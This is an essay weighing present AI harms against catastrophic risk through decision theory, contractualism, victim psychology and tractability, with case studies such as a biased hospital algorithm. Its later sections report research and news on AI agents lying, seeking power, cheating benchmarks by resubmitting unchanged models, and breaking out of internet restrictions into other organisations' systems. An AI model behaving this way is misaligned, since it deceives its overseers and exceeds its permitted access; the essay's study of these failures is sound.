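Difference-making risk aversion is a reason to put present harms first that doesn't depend on AI being weak. Hilary Greaves explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that humanity will either go extinct prematurely or it won't, and the chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome is minuscule. That remains true however capable AI becomes. If the chance of catastrophe in the example rose from 10% to 90%, and B still lowered it by 1 in 100,000, B would still be worth 0.8 of a life to our funder, so she would choose A even though she expected nearly everybody to die.

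Greaves and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses this way isn't acting purely out of benevolence, which they take to be a concern for the world to go better. In their example, a coin toss determines how much good the world will contain if nobody acts, with 10 units on heads and none on tails. A donor could add 10 units either way, leaving the world with 20 on heads or 10 on tails. Or she could add nothing on heads and 21 on tails, leaving it with 10 or 21. Both options give the world an even chance of ending up with 10, but the other possible outcome is 21 under the second option and only 20 under the first, so the second is plainly better. But a sufficiently cautious donor who looks only at her own contribution will choose the first, because it guarantees that she adds 10, while the second gives her an even chance of adding 21 or nothing.

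A group of such donors can do worse still. In another of their examples, two people each choose between a safe rescue and a risky one. The safe rescue saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four people or nobody, and exactly one of the two risky rescues will succeed. If both people take the risky option, they are certain to save four lives between them and do no harm. If both take the safe option because each wants to be sure of having saved somebody, they still save four lives but also do some harm, which is certainly worse.

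Actions A and B have a related problem. If 10,000 funders each face the same choice and their efforts add up, they can avert 10 million deaths by all choosing A or remove the whole 10% risk by all choosing B. A cautious funder who controlled all the money would square the 10% to get 1%, count B as averting 1% of 8 billion deaths, or 80 million, and choose B. But if the same money were divided among 10,000 equally cautious funders, each would choose A. It is hard to see why the right use of the money should depend on how many people control it.

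The funders could agree to judge their choices by the difference they make as a group. Greaves and colleagues mention this option, but ask why the group should include only those particular people. If it includes everyone, the funders are more or less back to caring about how the world turns out. *Better difference-making views*, a reply to these objections, proposes other repairs, such as no longer measuring what people achieve against doing nothing. These repairs may well avoid some of the paradoxes, but they also change the preference that favoured A, so anyone using it to argue for putting present harms first would have to check that it still favours A.

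In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) rejects both kinds of caution when other people's welfare is at stake. He argues that people may be as careful as they like with their own lives but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. If he is right, this argument for putting present harms first would fail. Outcome risk aversion would also no longer give B extra weight, though B would still have the higher expected value.

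Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors really want their own lives to mean something. A donor who pays for bed nets and saves children from malaria has done something significant. One who pays for work to prevent extinction will probably never know whether it mattered, and most likely it didn't. Wanting one's life to mean something is an understandable motive for a person deciding what to do with her own savings. But it seems a poor basis for ranking the problems that a government or a large foundation should work on, because the people these institutions are supposed to help gain nothing from an official's sense of achievement.

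### Sure harms and sure remedies

The example stipulated that A is certain to work, but present harms are often much less clear-cut. In *No need to wait for the future*, the Oxford Internet Institute's posting of the commentary quoted earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter cite an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. They add that nobody can be sure of AI's full environmental impact because the data aren't public. The cause of a harm can be as unclear as its size, as it was in the Dutch benefits affair.

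Even a harm that has certainly happened may have no certain remedy. Suppose a campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of securing a law that prevents a million serious harms from deepfakes, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 1,000, the same as A's. But to a funder who squares probabilities and considers the difference she herself makes, the campaign is worth 1. By that measure she should fund something with proven results instead, and the same reasoning counts against most lawsuits, investigations and attempts to reform a benefits office. A funder who wants to be sure of doing good therefore has reason to prefer well-tested remedies to long shots, and much of what advocates of putting present harms first do is a long shot. The best-tested remedy she can find might have nothing to do with AI.

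### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to reject B is to say that a probability of 1 in 100,000 is small enough to ignore. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed something like this in 1714, and several philosophers have revived it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it's tempting. In their example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers more swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its previous value. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. She accepts 50,000 of them and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving her an unimaginably long life.

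Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive implications. A reckless theory requires accepting every trade of a slightly lower chance for a much larger gain, even after repeated trades have made the chance tiny. A timid theory at some point requires refusing an arbitrarily large gain because of a tiny increase in risk. The third kind of theory allows one option to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Someone who gives priority to preventing uncertain catastrophes because of their expected value should admit that the same reasoning, pushed far enough, is reckless. People who ignore tiny probabilities avoid recklessness by being timid.

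The simple version of their rule has a further defect, because one can divide any outcome into more specific ones. An AI catastrophe might involve this pathogen or that one, released in March or in April. If one describes the possibilities finely enough, each falls below the threshold, as does every possible way of surviving. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are. One then ignores an extremely bad outcome, except to break ties, only if the chance of something that bad or worse is below the threshold. They still think the repaired rule is implausibly timid.

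For the choice between A and B, it matters which probability the funder calls tiny. Suppose she ignores anything below 1 in 10,000. The 10% chance of catastrophe is a thousand times too large to ignore. The 1 in 100,000 chance that her action prevents it does fall below the threshold, but, as Greaves and colleagues point out, she is then applying the rule to her own difference and not to the state of the world. She inherits the problem of the 10,000 funders, each of whom can ignore a contribution that together would remove the danger. (Drivers who applied the rule to each trip would never wear seat belts.)

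If she applies the rule to the catastrophe itself, it helps her only while the catastrophe is improbable enough. The rule lets her set aside a one-in-a-million chance, but not the superforecasters' 0.38%, unless her threshold is so high that she would also ignore most of the dangers that people insure against. No fact about AI could refute the rule, but she could no longer use it to set the catastrophe aside if a gain in AI capability made the catastrophe likely enough.

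### "Big bang, low bar"

Bernoulli's followers ignore risks below a fixed probability, but the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the threshold should fall as the possible disaster gets worse. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it nearer 1 in 100. AI might endanger eight billion people, so Price suggests a stricter standard, roughly that of commercial aviation, which has one serious accident in about ten million flights. He calls the comparison very crude, and a risk per flight doesn't translate neatly into a risk per AI model or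 per century, but 0.38% is tens of thousands of times higher than the aviation rate.

Price's main target is *Nature*'s 2023 editorial on AI doomsday, which he had already criticised with Matthew Connelly. The editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". It compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. Price doesn't claim to know that the danger is real, but he objects that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise to rule it out with the confidence that a danger of this size requires. He also objects that they questioned the motives of leading scientists who were worried about it. The editors might be right about those motives, but a company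 can profit from talk of a real danger.

Price also answers two objections. The first is that the probabilities are soft. He replies that risk managers nearly always work with rough and contested judgements, and that doing nothing is one of the options they have to assess. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of huge disasters always matter, anyone can stop any project by describing a sufficiently terrible result. Price concedes that people would need experts to tell them which warnings to take seriously, but thinks the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

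The best reply to Price accepts that the burden of proof should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong, but disputes which mistake would be worse. Price notes that criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that anyone who wants the state to limit people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, has to justify the probability used to support the limit. They also expect restricting AI development to increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, there is a potential disaster on both sides, and a low standard of proof gives no guidance. Price's answer to Pascal's mugging also relies on expert estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can check.

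This is a good reply to someone who wants to ban open models because of a 3% estimate. It is much weaker against a foundation that wants to spend its next million on research into loss of control, because the grant would restrict nobody, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. But Price's principle doesn't imply that the foundation should choose this research over an audit of hospital software. The principle sets a threshold for taking a danger seriously, and present harms meet it too. Price wants the same community of researchers to work on both.

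## Identifiable victims and merely statistical ones

In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that strangers will post small change to a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to stay alive until Christmas. But hardly anyone will give money if Massachusetts hospitals will get slightly worse without a new sales tax and a few more patients will die as a result. The girl is an identified victim, while the patients are statistical victims because we know roughly how many will die but not who they are.

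Schelling also introduced the term "value of statistical life" (Banzhaf 2014, *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*). He hoped to avoid pricing anyone's life by considering what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, and none of them would have to say what a life is worth. Governments now routinely use such figures to decide which safety measures are worth their cost.

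The bioethicist Albert Jonsen doubted that people could keep to this kind of arithmetic. In *Bentham in a box* (1986), he compared health planners with Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who wanted to settle moral questions by adding up pleasures and pains. Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue", which *The rule of rescue* (2003) explains as the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. Few doctors would want to tell a patient who needs a heart transplant that the hospital might save more lives by spending the money on blood-pressure tablets.

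Feeling this imperative doesn't show that people have a duty to act on it, and they might have such a duty even if most of them never felt the imperative. In *Rationing and life-saving treatments*, Hope (2001) considered and rejected six reasons for giving identifiable patients priority.

### How donors respond to a named child

In the best-known experiments on the feeling, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others gave statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans.

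Half of the 121 people in the first experiment began by reading a short lesson about this tendency. Among those who did not read the lesson, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the statistics gave $1.17. Among those who did, the averages were $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims, so the lesson narrowed the gap mainly by reducing gifts to Rokia. The type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations that the experiment's other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.06).

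In a second experiment, with 99 people, it made no difference whether the lesson said that people give "more" to identifiable victims or "less" to statistical ones. In a third, with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 for Rokia with the statistics. In the last, with 165 people, those who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia less than those who had just described their feelings, but neither exercise changed what people gave to statistical victims.

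Later work has found much weaker support for the effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, or 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly under conditions like those in Rokia's case, such as a photograph of a single poor child who bears little blame for her situation.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) then repeated parts of the original work with hypothetical donations and found no effect. FORRT, an online record of replications, reports their partial eta squared as 0.000 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.003) in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, tested 2,003 Americans online on a related experiment and found no difference between a single identified victim and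 a single unidentified one. FORRT lists that replication as a failure too. Feldman worked on both projects, so they are not fully independent, and people may treat hypothetical money differently from five real dollars. Still, the original effect was probably much smaller than it looked.

Researchers have trouble finding the bias towards identified victims that people on both sides of the AI dispute rely on. Some use it to dismiss concern about present harms, while others defend that concern by saying that everybody naturally cares more about identified people.

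A different bias might even favour concern about catastrophic risk. Small and colleagues cite research, including Jenni and Loewenstein's *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (1997), which suggests that people respond more to the proportion of a group that dies than to the number. Ten deaths in a village of 200 horrify people more than ten deaths in a country of many millions, and extinction would kill everyone.

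### Comparing complaints one at a time

The moral claim needs an argument that doesn't depend on what donors feel. The most developed one comes from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an action is right only if we can justify it to each person individually. People may object only on their own behalf, so their complaints can't be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. We should save Ann even if a billion people would get headaches, because each of them would suffer only one and so has a weaker complaint than hers.

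In real decisions we seldom know who will be hurt. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, extended the view to cover risk, and on Rüger's account his method works like this:

1. Take one person and ask how much worse off she could end up under one option than under the other.
2. Multiply that loss by her chance of suffering it, judged before anyone knows the outcome. This gives her ex ante complaint ("ex ante" means beforehand).
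3. Do the same for everybody else, and compare the complaints one against another without adding any of them up.
4. Choose the option that leaves the strongest single complaint as weak as possible.

Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children will die if we use the second vaccine, but beforehand each child's complaint is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and much weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis. So Frick would use the risky vaccine. He would not use a third vaccine that saved 999,000 children but was certain to fail for a thousand whom a genetic test had already identified. The expected number of deaths is the same, but each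 of those thousand children could object to certain death.

Another of his cases is close to Jonsen's rule of rescue. A miner called Jones is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners by cutting each one's chance of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. On Frick's method we should rescue Jones, because he faces certain death and each of the others would gain only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk.

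This argument depends on Jones bearing a very large risk by himself, not on our knowing his name. Norman Daniels, a philosopher who wrote about justice in health care, considered whether this concentration of risk could justify favouring identified victims, and argued that reasonable people disagree about how much weight it deserves. Public health officials face the same choice when they must decide between helping a few people in great danger and many people in slight danger. The larger group may well account for more deaths, which epidemiologists call Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks views like Frick's match our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps can't match all of them.

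Rüger gives an example in which a harm can be concentrated on one person without our knowing who that person is. A villain has put each of 26 hostages in a glass box, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. He makes you choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but shatter and permanently scar each hostage. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, her complaint is by far the strongest, and you should save her.

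Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, a life with the scars at 9.5 and death at 0. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. So on Frick's method you should let one person die to spare 25 people some scars. Rüger thinks contractualists should find this result alarming. The danger to whoever is in the ordinary box is just as great as before, and it is hard to see why hiding who is in which box should make it right to let that person die.

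Frick accepts that his view goes too far, at least when enough other people are at risk. If there were a thousand other miners instead of a hundred, making the mine safer would save 20 lives on average, and he thinks that at some number we should leave Jones to die. He gets this result by adding a separate principle about the overall loss of life. That concession matters a great deal when eight billion people are on the other side of the comparison.

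### A wrongful arrest and a biased hiring system

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters. Facial-recognition software had matched his driving-licence photograph to blurry footage of a man stealing watches. Officers held him for about 30 hours for a theft he hadn't committed. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to restrict how its police use such matches.

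For comparison, suppose a thousand qualified people from an ethnic minority apply for jobs through a biased hiring system. It invites 80 of them to an interview, when a fair system would have invited 100. Twenty people have lost an interview, but nobody can say which of the 920 rejected applicants they are. There may not even be a fact about which twenty they are, since engineers could have built a fair system in many ways and each version might have picked a different hundred.

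Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, calls victims of whom this is true "merely statistical people" and has written about our obligations to them. They are a problem for anyone who thinks that every wrong must have a particular victim. On that view, the employer has apparently wronged nobody by losing those 20 interviews, which is hard to believe.

Frick's method avoids the problem because every applicant had a complaint before the system ran, namely that it lowered her chance of an interview by two percentage points. But this complaint is very small, and anyone who dismisses catastrophic risk because it gives each of us only a small complaint would have to dismiss this one too.

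Many present harms resemble the hiring case more than the arrest. The ten patients whom the triage software audit would save in the earlier example are statistical victims, and so are most people whom a recommender system makes a little lonelier. Even Williams was a statistical victim until the police arrested him. When a city council decides whether to restrict facial recognition next year, it can't know whom the police would otherwise arrest by mistake. The risk to any one resident is tiny, although larger for Black residents, who make up most of the known American cases.

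Once the harm has happened, the victim's identity does matter, because the city has to know whom to compensate. But this is a claim to repair, which Frick's method doesn't explain well. Before the harm, a resident may have had almost no complaint against a useful police tool. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism therefore fails to show why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation.

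The appeal to identified victims works best when we know who is about to be hurt and can still prevent the harm. Both conditions hold for a woman whose faked nude pictures are spreading today, but not for most of the people whom better rules on AI would protect.

### Ten patients or AI security research

Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients, who will almost certainly live if he does and certainly die if he doesn't. Or he can fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people, which would halve each person's one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would save 50 lives on average, 40 more than the treatment.

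Judged before the outcome is known, each patient's complaint is nearly as strong as a complaint can be, and about two million times stronger than each citizen's. If Arthur may not add complaints up, he has to treat the patients.

Some philosophers allow harms to different people to be added up, but only within limits. They would let many cases of quadriplegia outweigh one death, but no number of headaches, because only quadriplegia is serious enough to be "relevant" to a death. Curran's test for relevance is whether a person may refuse to bear the smaller harm when bearing it would save a stranger from the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. Crossing it carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but most of us think he has to go. Curran infers that a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a near-certain death, however many people face the risk.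 Tomi Francis, who also allows limited adding up, disagrees. He thinks we should sometimes protect a large number of people from a small risk of serious harm instead of saving a few from certain harm, and he finds the ex ante view's priority for identified victims implausible.

Judging the research ex post, which means counting the complaints of whoever ends up being harmed, does not justify it, because an AI catastrophe would kill either nearly everyone in the country or no one. If each citizen's risk were independent of everybody else's, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the patients that he was letting them die so that 50 others would live. He can't tell them that, because he is almost certain that the research will save nobody.

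Curran's main target is work on behalf of people in the very far future, whose prospects we can rarely change with any confidence. She considers the objection that some catastrophes are much likelier than Arthur's, and replies that the size of the *reduction* matters more than the size of the risk. If a donation would lower a 10% risk only very slightly, each person still has only a weak complaint. She doesn't treat this as refuting work on catastrophes. The same reasoning would seem to count against preparing for natural disasters, and she thinks a plausible theory should at least permit us to work on such risks. She suspects that no theory can permit this and also forbid sacrificing one person to spare many others a trivial harm.

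### One grant or a whole policy

A legislature deciding whether to let companies build a dangerous kind of AI could change each person's risk by much more than Arthur's one donation would. The table shows what various reductions in risk are worth to someone who would otherwise live another 50 years, assuming the catastrophe would come soon and kill her.

| Reduction in her chance of death | Life she can expect to gain |
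|---|---|
| 5 in 10 million (Arthur's donation) | 13 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | a little over 4 hours |
| 0.38% | about 10 weeks |
| 10% | 5 years |

Thirty hours in a cell is plausibly worse for a person than losing four hours of life, but much less bad than losing five years. So if we must choose between a measure that would certainly keep an innocent man out of jail and a single grant that lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, or about four hours of expected life each, the man has the stronger complaint. But if we let companies expose everyone to a 10% chance of death, or about five years of expected life each, every person alive has a far stronger complaint than he does, even without adding complaints together.

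Yet the answer changes when one large decision is split into many small grants, as it did for the 10,000 cautious funders.

The comparison should at least use the same unit on both sides, such as one research grant against one audit, or a law on dangerous AI against a law on hiring software. Present harms are also larger when we assess whole policies. If fifty employers use the same biased system, someone who applies to all of them can expect to lose one interview and has a real complaint.

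Someone who faces certain death still has a stronger complaint than someone who faces a 10% chance of it. If we never add complaints up, we should save one patient before removing a 10% risk of death from all of humanity. I doubt many people would accept that, and Frick's extra principle about the overall loss of life seems designed for such cases. Limited adding up also gives a different answer here from the one it gave Arthur. Harry has to cross the road, but most people would let him stay where he was if crossing carried a 10% chance of death. So by Curran's test, a 10% risk of death is probably relevant to a certain death, and eight billion such complaints would easily outweigh those of ten patients. If the risk were 0.38%, it would be much less clear what Harry should do.

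The victims of an extinction aren't really unidentified either. Everyone alive would die, so we know who the victims would be but not whether it will happen. The contrast between known and unknown victims then becomes a disagreement about probability. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million can compare entire policies and still conclude that each person's expected loss is less than half an hour of life. Someone who puts it at 10% can't conclude this unless she thinks that no law could remove much of the risk or that AI would bring each person benefits worth more than five years of life.

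## Tractability: what can be fixed now

A hospital can replace a biased algorithm this year, but nobody knows how to make sure a superintelligent system would stay under human control. Lazar and colleagues used this difference in 2023 to argue that people can reduce the risks of existing AI without waiting for "some unpredictable scientific advance". Their argument doesn't assume that AI is weak, but it does assume that work on catastrophic risk currently achieves little, which new research could change.

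Tractability is the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. 80,000 Hours and other effective altruists combine it with two more measures. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. The value of an extra dollar is then a product:

good per extra dollar = good from solving the whole problem × share solved per 1% more effort × percentage increase in effort that a dollar buys

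The last term is larger for neglected problems, because a dollar adds a bigger percentage to a small budget.

Suppose biased medical software will kill 1,000 people, and $10 million is being spent on the problem. Doubling that spending would save 200 of them, or 20 per extra million dollars. Suppose a catastrophe has an expected death toll of 10 million, $100 million is being spent on preventing it, and doubling that would remove only a thousandth of the risk. This would save 10,000 expected lives, or 100 per extra million. The software problem is 200 times more tractable, but the next million would do five times as much good if spent on preventing the catastrophe. If spending on prevention were already $1 billion, and doubling it still removed only a thousandth of the risk, an extra million would save only 10 expected lives there, so it should go to the software instead.

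Anyone who puts present harms first because we can fix them needs the difference in tractability to be big enough to make up for any difference in scale.

### A cost score that missed sick patients

The best argument that present harms are tractable is that researchers can observe how they happen, test a remedy, and find out fairly soon if it has failed. A well-known example comes from American hospitals before large language models.

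US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the software's inputs, its predictions and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, far more data than outside researchers usually get.

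Hospitals wanted to know who would need the most care, but the software predicted who would cost the most, using the previous year's insurance claims and leaving out race. Sicker people usually get more treatment, which makes cost seem a sensible proxy for need, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. So although the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

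Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract presents this increase as the result of remedying the disparity, but the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had made its predictions, and no hospital has that information in advance. When the researchers trained a new algorithm to predict chronic illness, the Black share of its highest-risk group was 26.7%, compared with 14.1% for an algorithm trained the same way to predict cost.

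The manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, it changed the model to predict a mixture of health and cost instead of future cost alone, and kept the rest of the model the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Few serious injustices are easier to fix. But the reduction was measured on the manufacturer's data, and in 2019 the improved version was still only planned.

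### Repairs that work on data

Later research found that removing inputs can also repair such errors, because extra information can just make an algorithm better at predicting the wrong thing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital data. It kept cost as the thing to predict, but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs. The simpler model found more patients with serious needs, and selected more Black patients, at every programme size tested.

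Removing race from an algorithm doesn't always help, though. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a setting where family medical history was less completely reported for some racial groups than for others. Black participants made up 74.4% of the top half of predicted risk under an algorithm that took race into account, compared with 66.1% under one that ignored it. Somebody has to work out where the error comes from in each case, but that may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing the least biased outcome to predict, and tests it on the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

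There is much less evidence from hospitals. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, including the one by Obermeyer and colleagues. Most reported reducing bias, but all used past records and none tested its repair in a real clinical setting. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, looked at 16 studies published up to October 2024 and judged that five had some clinical validation and none had evidence from use in practice.

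We know how to make these algorithms score better on measures of fairness, but these reviews don't show whether any patient became healthier as a result. Hospitals could find out by following patients after repairing an algorithm. Work on present harms has the advantage that feedback can come quickly, but only if someone collects it.

### Technical and political tractability

A problem is technically tractable if people know how to fix it, and politically tractable if those with power over it are likely to adopt the fix. Some present harms have no technical fix. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, warn that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical problems of criminal justice unsolved. Other harms have a technical fix, but nobody with the power to adopt it wants to.

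The European Union's AI Act treats software for hiring, lending and public benefits as high-risk, and requires its makers and users to manage and document the risks. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. But as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, less than a year after users of X began asking Grok to undress women.

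Researchers have known about biased hiring software for much longer than that. The difference is probably political. Hardly anyone will publicly defend software that undresses strangers, whereas the high-risk duties would make thousands of ordinary employers, banks and public agencies change how they work, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready. (Passing the ban was the easy part, and enforcing it against anonymous users with freely available models may be much harder.)

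A law can also take effect and change very little. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits on the websites of 18. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because the law largely lets employers decide whether their software is covered. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

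New York already has a method for these audits, so an extra dollar would probably do more good paying for inspectors than for a better audit. Funders who call present harms tractable often mean the technical problem, but then spend most of their effort on the political one.

### Measuring alignment failures

For a long time, researchers who worried about loss of control had little they could measure. Existing models now do small-scale versions of things that would be dangerous in a far more capable system, such as lying under pressure or covertly acquiring resources, and public benchmarks test how often this happens. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied whether AI agents could use these benchmarks to find remedies.

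They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and social bias. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted its code to another AI, which checked for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

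The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% honest answers to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each of three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

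The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose their own methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans got only one attempt, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150. Anthropic was also reporting on its own model. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents also outperformed human researchers at training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, a problem closer to the control of superintelligence.

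None of this helps with failures that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues note that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes every experiment slow. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. No cheat became a reported method, but these agents made little effort to avoid detection.

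A deception benchmark is a proxy, just as cost was a proxy for illness. The hospital software predicted cost well and still missed sick Black patients, and a model could score well on honesty tests and still deceive people when the stakes were high. Obermeyer and colleagues found the software's error by looking at medical records, but no records would show whether a particular piece of safety training had prevented a catastrophe. So the deception study makes it much harder to claim that nothing useful can be done about loss of control, but we still don't know how much catastrophic risk an extra dollar removes.

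It also makes some present harms look more tractable. Besides social bias, the ten failures include privacy violations and claims that a source doesn't support.

### Stopping a training run

AI companies can also pause their own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026 after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust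 of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses needed no scientific breakthrough or new law. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and it is unclear whether a few weeks made anyone safer. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Kan and colleagues' benchmark, so the pauses hadn't delayed newer models for long. A pause is more useful if researchers can use the time, and a 48-hour search for remedies would fit easily into two weeks.

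### Deadlines

Tractability measures what effort would achieve now, but the best order for projects also depends on what each would achieve if done later. Suppose a small team can do one project this year and another next year. Fixing a benefits agency's software would prevent 100 serious harms a year for the next ten years, or 1,000 if the team does it now and 900 if it waits. A safeguard for the next generation of AI would prevent 300 equally serious harms in expectation, but only if the team finishes it this year, before that generation arrives. Starting with the safeguard would therefore prevent 1,200 harms in expectation, compared with 1,000 if the team starts with the software.

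So the safeguard should come first, even though the software project does more than three times as much good. The order depends on how much each project loses by waiting, which is 300 for the safeguard and 100 for the software. The agency will harm those 100 people in the meantime, and someone who gives enough extra weight to harms to disadvantaged people could still start with the software.

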